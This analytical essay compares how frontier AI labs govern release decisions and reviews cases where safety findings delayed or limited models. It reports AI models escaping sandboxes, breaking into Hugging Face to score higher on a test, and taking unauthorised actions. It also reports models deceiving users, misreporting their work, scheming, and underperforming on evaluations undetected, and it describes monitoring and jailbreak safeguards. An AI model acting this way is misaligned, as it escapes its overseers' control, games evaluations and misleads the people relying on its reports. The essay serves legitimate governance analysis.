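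The last step is OpenAI's board of directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework doesn't require leadership to wait for the committee before a launch. By the time directors reverse a release, customers may depend on the model and attackers may already have used it, so the power to reverse a release is much less useful than the power to approve one beforehand. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave the committee something closer to approval power, but the framework still describes the older arrangement.

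### A model that crosses High for cybersecurity

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it can automatically find and exploit the kind of software flaws that attackers use in practice, or if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Before deploying such a model externally, OpenAI must have strong security controls to prevent its theft and strong safeguards against misuse. Large-scale internal deployment also requires safeguards in case the model itself does harm without anyone asking it to.

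The Safeguards Report would have to cover how a criminal might use the model, for instance to break into a hospital's network. OpenAI accepts three kinds of answer. The first is that the criminal can't get help because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks. The second is that monitoring will catch the criminal before the damage reaches an unacceptable scale. The third is that OpenAI gives access only to people who would not use the model this way. Each answer needs evidence, such as how much effort red-teamers spent on each successful jailbreak, how long staff take to close a new one, or how many accounts a tester can open without detection.

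OpenAI can argue that a model won't do severe harm on its own because it can't work unsupervised, it has good values, it follows instructions reliably, monitors and people would stop it, or it can't escape its sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs. One good argument is enough if it covers every plausible route to severe harm. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a sandbox, so OpenAI would now have trouble relying on isolation alone.

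The Safety Advisory Group must then judge whether all this "sufficiently minimizes" the risk. The framework sets no maximum probability of severe harm, and two careful people could read the same report and disagree, so it matters that leadership controls who is in the group. The Future of Life Institute wants measurable thresholds that outsiders can enforce. Any number would be hard to defend because nobody knows much about the odds of a catastrophic cyberattack, but without one it is very hard to show that OpenAI has broken its own rule.

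The safeguards required at High depend on the subject. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 version, describes the differences. A model rated High in biology needs security controls and misuse safeguards, but the basic requirements do not include the misalignment safeguards that apply to large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. For a model rated High in AI self-improvement, the framework lists only security controls. That is a light requirement, since OpenAI defines such a model as one that helps every researcher in the company as much as a capable research engineer would.

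### What changes at Critical

Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such systems from a general instruction. At this level the rules apply to development as well as deployment, so OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

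OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for models that meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold, but Astra reached it before the update. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model met the threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The company released Astra two days later, still without a new version of the framework. The post requires protection against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model, both during development and before deployment.

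Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the company improvised these measures when it needed them, though the framework was meant to settle them beforehand. This seems right about the order of events. The threshold did have some effect, since OpenAI held back part of its work on Astra while it strengthened the protections. But a rule to halt until the company has specified the safeguards is weak if the company can specify them while preparing the launch.

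OpenAI had already added new rules in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

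Under this rule, staff far below the chief executive can stop a run, and doubt counts in favour of stopping. In the release procedure, doubt leads to a request for more evidence, and leadership can go ahead anyway. The monitoring requires computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference computing it covers (inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because the figure is not a share of all OpenAI's computing.

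In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration and said a framework to codify the practices was still in progress. If OpenAI makes the proposal binding, safety researchers will get a formal say much earlier, when the lab has spent less on the model and has no launch date to protect.

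OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to satisfy laws in California and the European Union. It defines severe harm much more broadly than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. It also brings back manipulation as a risk category, although without concrete risk tiers. OpenAI commits in it not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who decides on deployment.

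OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Not For Private Gain questions this because a newer document, which OpenAI can be penalized under California law for violating, leaves out several of the framework's promises. These include the promise to halt development at Critical. The two also differ in scope, since the Preparedness Framework applies to internal use and development, while the newer document mostly covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally.

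### How the other labs decide

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before OpenAI had a framework. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections for more dangerous models, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its protections were inadequate for a model's abilities. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions, staff wrote a capability report and a safeguards report (OpenAI acknowledges that its own two reports parallel these). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided together. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, received the decision and the evidence.

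Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in version 3 of the policy, from February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it will delay development if it believes both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promised to publish regular Risk Reports on its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safeguards, and to get outside review of some of the reports. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while others continued.

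Kaplan's argument has some force, because if the most careful lab stops and the others don't, the most capable models will come from less careful labs, and the careful one will have less money and influence. But Anthropic judges for itself whether it is in the lead. Several labs can each believe they are level with or slightly behind a competitor, and under a rule like this none of them would have to stop. Outsiders learn more about a model from Risk Reports than they did under the old policy, but Anthropic doesn't have to act on what it reports.

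Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with extending the framework to manipulation and misalignment. Researchers test models at intervals so that they have warning before a model reaches a threshold. If a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before Google deploys the model externally. Google's 2025 documents name several such bodies, including an AGI Safety Council inside Google DeepMind. Google has published much less than OpenAI about what happens when a council and an executive disagree.

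Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes and assesses whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one. If so, Meta rates the model Critical and says it will stop development. If the model would only give significant help, Meta rates it High and will not release it until mitigations have reduced the risk. Senior managers make these decisions. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework when it chose its criteria for which risks to track.

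xAI's framework of August 2025 is unusual in using numbers. The model should answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted requests, and it should lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Anyone with access to the model and the benchmark could check the second figure. But a model that lied in 49% of the cases would pass, so a precise threshold is not necessarily a demanding one.

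| Lab | Who tests | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety researchers, sometimes with outside evaluators | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The board; its Safety and Security Committee can require a halt |
| Anthropic | Safety researchers, sometimes with outside evaluators | The staff who write the reports, after internal review | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, most of which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects |
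| Google DeepMind | Evaluation teams | The staff who write the safety case | Internal governance councils | Google's senior management |
| Meta | Research teams, with outside experts on some threats | Internal reviewers | Senior managers | Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes |
| xAI | Internal staff | Risk owners for each subject | Management | SpaceX, its owner, which Elon Musk controls |

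In every row, the people who run the tests work for the people who decide. The last column lists someone other than management or a controlling owner only for OpenAI and Anthropic.

### When a rival releases first

A lab that sets limits for itself has to consider what it will do if another lab ignores them. Suppose a competitor releases a model that has almost no safeguards and can help amateurs attack power grids. Anyone who wants that help can now get it, so a second lab may add very little to the danger by releasing a similar model with moderate safeguards. If it held the model back, it would mainly lose customers.

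Under the heading of marginal risk, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in one subject area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. Its own safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

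The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful of the three, because staff, journalists and regulators would at least know that the standard had dropped. The requirement to stay ahead of the rival is weaker than it sounds, because it compares OpenAI with the least careful developer. If that developer has hardly any safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still comply. Other labs could then cite OpenAI's lower standard as well as the rival's. OpenAI would also judge the overall risk itself, at a time when a competitor is winning its customers.

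Rivals' behaviour can affect a release even without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from models that other companies have already deployed. The framework does not attach the three conditions to this ordinary judgement, so if the group found a model's safeguards acceptable partly because a similar model was already on the market, it might never have to announce that OpenAI had relaxed anything.

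Before 2026, Anthropic's policy had a comparable clause that allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and the extra risk from Anthropic would be small. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The February 2026 revision made competition part of the policy's basic design rather than an exception. Google DeepMind has also written that some of its mitigations are worth much less unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on what others do.

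All these clauses rest on the assumption that a second dangerous model adds little to the risk from the first. This is plausible for two nearly identical models, but much less so if the new one is cheaper, more reliable or available to a billion people. A lab also has to estimate the strength of a rival's safeguards, largely from what the rival has published about them.

### Control above management

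OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Bret Taylor as chair and Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman as members (OpenAI, 2024). Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. As chief executive, Altman was helping to oversee decisions that he was also responsible for making. He left the committee that September, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024), and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

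The committee's powers changed in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring on conditions. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The committee is now part of the Foundation's board and can require safeguards or halt a release. Kolter has testified that the committee formally requested a delay twice.

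On paper, this is the strongest check on a release decision at any of the five labs. Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can make full use of it. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders don't know which decisions need the committee's approval. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where they must disregard shareholders' interests on safety questions but consider them on other matters. Two recent appointees to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

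Until September 2026, Kolter was the only director who sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The restructuring agreements required a second such director within a year, and Paul Christiano appears to be the second. Christiano led the 2017 research behind RLHF, and later founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. The OpenAI Foundation more precisely describes him as a director of the Foundation, a member of the Safety and Security Committee, and a non-voting observer on the company's board.

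Christiano's appointment gives the committee a second member who can read a Safeguards Report as a specialist and notice what is missing from it. This is an improvement, but the committee still depends on the company to tell it what is happening. An expert who hears about a problem a week before launch must choose between delaying the model on incomplete evidence and allowing its release.

Anthropic relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the trustees do not approve models. If they thought management was releasing models recklessly, their main remedy would be to elect directors who would overrule or replace the chief executive, which is drastic and probably slow. On most matters outside the trust's control, the co-founders hold a majority of the votes. This protects management from investors who want faster releases, but it also leaves outside shareholders very little they could do if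 they thought Anthropic was taking too much risk.

Anthropic's design mainly defends against commercial pressure from investors, and it works best if the founders are careful. OpenAI's committee can intervene in a single release, which is more useful when the chief executive wants to hurry. At both companies, the check depends on a few part-time people acting against managers they know well and who control most of their information.

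### The three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk among what they call three lines of defence. The first line is the managers and staff whose work creates the risk. The second is specialists in risk and compliance, who advise the first line, set limits for it and challenge it. The third is internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing what they claim, and who report to the board instead of the executives whose work they examine.

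Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that AI companies adopt this model. He argued that it could reveal risks that nobody is handling, make risk management more effective, and help the board oversee management. He acknowledged that there is little good evidence of how well the model works. Banks with all three lines have still had disastrous failures, sometimes because staff in each line assumed that another line had dealt with the problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise treats traditional risk management as a useful starting point for frontier AI.

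OpenAI's model builders are clearly in the first line. Its safety researchers are harder to place, because those who do alignment training help make the product, which is first-line work, while those who run capability evaluations do second-line work. Since the reorganisation of July 2026, the builders and the people who should challenge them have reported to the same vice president.

The Safety Advisory Group is OpenAI's closest equivalent to a second line at company level, but it lacks a protection that is standard in banking. Under international guidance for banks, the board or its risk committee should approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer, who should be able to reach the board without going through the chief executive. At OpenAI, leadership appoints the advisory group, decides whether to renew its members' terms, and receives its recommendations. A member who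 objected to several launches in a row could lose their seat within a year without anyone having to give a reason. OpenAI could easily fix this by letting the Safety and Security Committee make the appointments.

OpenAI's published design mostly lacks the third line, a permanent internal audit team that checks whether the company is following its safety procedures, without waiting for a complaint, and tells the board if it isn't. OpenAI promises to investigate reported violations of its framework and uses outside auditors for its security controls, but neither replaces such a team. The Safety and Security Committee cannot easily do this work itself, because it is part of the board that the team would report to and has no known staff.

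An audit might have caught the problems that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's disclosures, recounts that in May 2026 a team noticed that AI agents that should have been separate were leaving each other messages, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to an evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. The company's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on those evaluations.

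Several people at OpenAI therefore knew part of the finding weeks before the models reached Hugging Face. The framework's main route to leadership begins when staff prepare a model for deployment, but these warnings came from testing and research. The framework also includes a fast track for urgent risks, but somebody first has to recognise that a risk is urgent. Whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier escapes is still not public.

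## When safety findings delayed or limited a model

Anthropic and OpenAI have both cited safety as the reason for holding back models or stopping work on them. Outsiders can rarely check whether safety was the actual reason. Other possible reasons include a shortage of chips to serve the model, the good publicity that caution attracts, legal concerns, government scrutiny, and a recent public incident.

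The best evidence that a finding mattered is that managers abandoned a plan because of it, such as a launch date they had set before seeing the test results, but labs seldom publish such plans. What the finding changed also matters, because a lab usually gives up far more by dropping a finished model than by releasing it with an extra filter. Most of the findings that labs acted on between May 2025 and November 2026 changed the terms of a release without preventing it.

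### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections it had never applied to a model before, because of concerns about biological weapons. In one trial, Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring such a weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while people who could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. The trial was small, and drafting a plan doesn't show that someone could carry it out. But Anthropic's staff could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, as they had been able to do for every earlier model.

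Anthropic's policy at the time gave the decision to Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, then its Responsible Scaling Officer. They released the model with no known delay but with stricter safeguards. Anthropic added classifiers that block a narrow range of questions about weapons, offered bounties for jailbreaks that got past them, and protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights.

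Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that in October 2026 Amodei still counted the biological safeguards among Anthropic's sacrifices. Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. He also said the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

Few of the other explanations fit this case. There had been no accident, no government had demanded the step, and Anthropic had enough computing power to start selling the model immediately. Publicity is more plausible, because a company known for caution benefits from being the first to invoke its own rule. But the cost of the classifiers continued long after the announcement stopped attracting attention.

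By May 2025, the safety researchers had little need to argue for stronger protections, because Anthropic had promised them in 2023 for models with this kind of ability and had spent months building the classifiers. However, the rule was somewhat flexible. About a week before the launch, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to no longer require protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders, which made the standard easier to meet in time.

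Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, found that an early version of the same model schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it even internally. Anthropic trained the model further and reported that the problem was largely gone from the final version. This was a small sacrifice for the company, since the early version was never meant to be the product. Developers probably handle many safety findings this way, fixing the fault before there is a launch to delay.

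### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic first had models in what it calls the Mythos class in February 2026, and they were exceptionally good at hacking. In one test, Mythos Preview escaped its sandbox and chained together a series of exploits to reach the open internet. *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (Bau, 2026) reports that the researcher Sam Bowman found out when the model emailed him while he was in a park.

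In April, Anthropic announced that it would not put Mythos Preview on general sale. It gave access through Project Glasswing to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, so they could find and repair flaws before other labs' models caught up. On 9 June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI #172* that these safeguards were controversial from the start. Within days, a government order interrupted the release.

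Amodei says the delay ran from February to June and probably used up much of Anthropic's lead of several months. The safety finding probably accounts for the two months after April but only part of the two before, since a lab would normally spend some weeks testing a new model before selling it. The lead was still valuable. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. This suggests that Anthropic gave up a good part of its time ahead of competitors, and that defenders had only a few months to use their head start.

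A shortage of computing power is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Anthropic's most powerful model was presumably expensive to run, and the company began signing its computing deals with SpaceX in May, between the restricted preview and the general release. A shortage may have made it easier to keep the number of users small. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose cyber defenders, since a company that was only short of chips could have sold access to the highest bidders.

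Publicity is harder to dismiss as a motive, because announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises how good it is. Bau compares the case with GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI held back in 2019. He thought that decision was for show, since OpenAI had nothing at stake and the model turned out to be fine. With Mythos, the danger had already appeared in the lab, and Anthropic had a fast-growing coding business that could have sold the model immediately. The difference Bau describes is real, although he admits he has long believed in Anthropic's approach.

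Anthropic's plan to sell shares makes its motive harder to judge. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called on leading labs to slow down or pause on 4 June, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion. Warning that its models are powerful might help Anthropic sell shares. But Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), citing The Information, reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible.

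Anthropic had softened its promise to pause in February, the same month it first had a Mythos-class model, though the timing may be a coincidence. Management had more freedom in April 2026 than it had with Opus 4, and it still chose to restrict the model. Amodei wrote in June that Mythos Preview had shown AI models to be tools of national strategic importance, so the safety researchers were reporting to someone who already took such risks seriously. Their tests still mattered, because without them Anthropic would have had no reason to single out hacking or to treat this model differently from the previous one.

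### OpenAI's pause and the rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's first measures in the summer of 2026 followed an accident in July, when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems to score higher on a test of hacking ability. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

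OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It needed the time partly because its monitoring had never covered all the training and testing in which models used tools.

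OpenAI's evaluators tested Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, over a few days in early August. On the night of August 6, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The next day, OpenAI announced that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It has not said who made the decision.

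More tests confirmed the concern. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from known flaws. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that let it run commands on the computer itself after a browser opened a file.

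OpenAI still put Astra on sale on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the first restrictions. It had never published a launch date, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, and planned to extend it to Daybreak Blue, an existing programme for defenders. Other customers got a model with extra monitors that can halt a task midway, and OpenAI warned that these would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

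OpenAI based its clearance of Astra on two main kinds of evidence. The first was resistance to misuse, measured by a set of cyber jailbreak tests in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The second was the model's own behaviour when it had a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. Researchers tested this by taking the hardest tasks from the kind of evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and placing tempting targets nearby. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

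That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test itself, and a model might behave well because it recognises the situation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that when researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. A perfect result is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a less capable model, though this doesn't mean that Astra was hiding anything in the tests that cleared it.

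The accident explains the training pause by itself, but it doesn't explain the Critical rating, which came from tests of a different model and would have triggered OpenAI's own rules in any case. Altman said that the accident forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI later told journalists that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Fortune (2026) reported. That may be true of the safeguards for Astra.

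Government pressure was also building, with some lawmakers calling for new controls. One proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, appears in a news report about OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, posted on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. However, a White House official said that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If so, nobody ordered the delay, though OpenAI may have preferred to act before anyone did. Legal risk probably mattered too, because after one break-in at another company, OpenAI would have found it very hard to defend itself in court over a second break-in by a model its own tests had flagged.

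At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The model continued to treat its environment as a simulation even after it met evidence that it was on the live internet, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had relayed Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The two statements are hard to reconcile, which is a reason to be careful with any lab's account of why it did or did not pause training.

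Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step but criticised them as ad hoc. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. An OpenAI commentator known as Roon was more cheerful, and hoped that next time the labs would slow down before they lost control of something.

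### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have powered ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. The model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One measured whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. These two faults are much worse together, because a user who gets a false report may never discover that the model exceeded its instructions.

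Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported the public explanation from Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, who described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* also attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. OpenAI has not published the test scores or the pass mark, and it has not said whether Altman readily agreed or had to be persuaded.

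Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that the new model's main attraction was going to be that it handled tasks better without human help. Exceeding instructions does the most harm in this kind of work. OpenAI lost an improved product, but the loss was bearable because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks and the company had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned for an upgrade.

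A shortage of computing power is a poor explanation for why OpenAI cancelled one model a week after launching two others. A desire for publicity doesn't fit very well either, since the Wall Street Journal broke the story and OpenAI confirmed it later the same day. The company could have leaked the news itself, but it's not obvious that having its head of safety tell the press that its newest model deceives people would help sales.

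The Hugging Face break-in better explains why OpenAI held the model back. The company was reportedly preparing to go public, and another accident involving a model that had failed its alignment tests could have been disastrous, including legally. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because businesses don't want an agent that lies about its work. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the case to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He found it strange that anyone was debating the decision, but said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm.

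These motives would all have existed without the tests, and OpenAI was still planning an October launch. The only difference between GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier the same month when its leaders faced the same pressures, was the test results. This is the clearest public case of a safety finding changing a decision.

Even people who welcomed the decision disliked how OpenAI had made it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited the company but argued that a private firm should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, wanted independent oversight of such choices. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem, and that developers need evidence of improvement beyond those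 tests. The warning applies to any successor that OpenAI trained to avoid the failures of GPT-6.1.

### Anthropic's delays in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and some of the coverage confused them. The six-week delay applies to the pretraining of a model that doesn't exist yet, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported it as a delay to a model's release. The other measures concern models that Anthropic has already trained.

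Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Staff had found that the classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. Anthropic did not say how long the pause would last.

The company had also delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting employees' use of it while testing continued and staff strengthened the monitoring. This is unusual because a lab's best model is also one of its best research tools. Anthropic will try a related rule for future models. After training one that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported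 that Amodei regards this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Two weeks is short, but it gives safety researchers some time with the model before other teams depend on it.

Anthropic will start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Amodei said the extra time was to better protect the model weights and improve alignment, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees are moving from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety work. Moving them may well slow Anthropic more than the six-week delay will.

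Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. His argument is reasonable if the chips would otherwise have been training the new model. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, where a commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and want the machines for the later stages of their training, which would make the pause part of a normal cycle. Another commenter replied that faking such a public promise would be egregious and that somebody would blow the whistle. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing what the machines are doing during the pause, but it has not done so.

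The timing also invites suspicion. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. With that much new money, the company can afford to wait, but it also has more to lose by misleading people, because shareholders can sue over false statements. The new Congress will sit in January, around the time the delay ends, and Amodei used the same essay to propose federal legislation. He openly presented Anthropic's measures as a way to show that it believed in the legislation's principles.

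Amodei said that no safety or security incident, and no credible concern about one, prompted the pretraining delay. If that is true, it rules out one explanation, but it also means that nobody has identified a specific finding that led to the delay. The decision seems to have come from a general judgement that security and alignment were behind where they should be. The pause in releases has a clearer cause, the weak classifiers, but outsiders do not know which models are waiting or how the classifiers failed.

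### Whether the researchers moved the decision

By the autumn of 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly favoured going more slowly. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. Amodei, Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI promised to push for international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

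In that climate, a safety researcher who recommended a delay was giving leaders a reason to do something many of them already said they wanted to do, so the later delays are weaker evidence of researchers' influence than they first appear. At Anthropic, it is also hard to separate the researchers from the leadership. Amodei was researching AI risk in 2016, years before he helped found the company.

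But a chief executive can favor caution in general without knowing which model to hold back, or for how long. OpenAI's leaders endorsed the letter but still planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra until the test results came in. In the better-documented cases, the findings also determined what kind of protection the lab added. Opus 4 got biology classifiers, Mythos got restricted access for cyber defenders, and GPT-6 Astra got monitors that can stop an agent. Researchers seem to have influenced these details more than the overall pace.

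The labs have also chosen most of these examples themselves. Amodei listed the Mythos delay among nine costly decisions while answering a critic of Anthropic's conduct over a leaked AI safety bill, and a company defending its record will not volunteer the findings it ignored. The ranking below therefore covers only known cases of restraint and cannot show how often safety findings change a lab's decisions. It gives most weight to cases where a specific finding came before the decision and changed it at some cost to the lab. Where one announcement covered measures with different causes, the table lists each measure separately.

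| Rank | Decision | Effect on the model | Best rival explanation | Evidence of researchers' influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Stopped the release | Fear of another accident before going public | Poor results on two tests overturned a planned launch |
| 2 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Limited access until June | Scarce computing | Tests identified the danger, and Anthropic gave up sales and part of its lead |
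| 3 | Anthropic adds protections to Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Changed the terms of release | Publicity | A test result triggered an earlier promise without outside pressure, but at modest cost |
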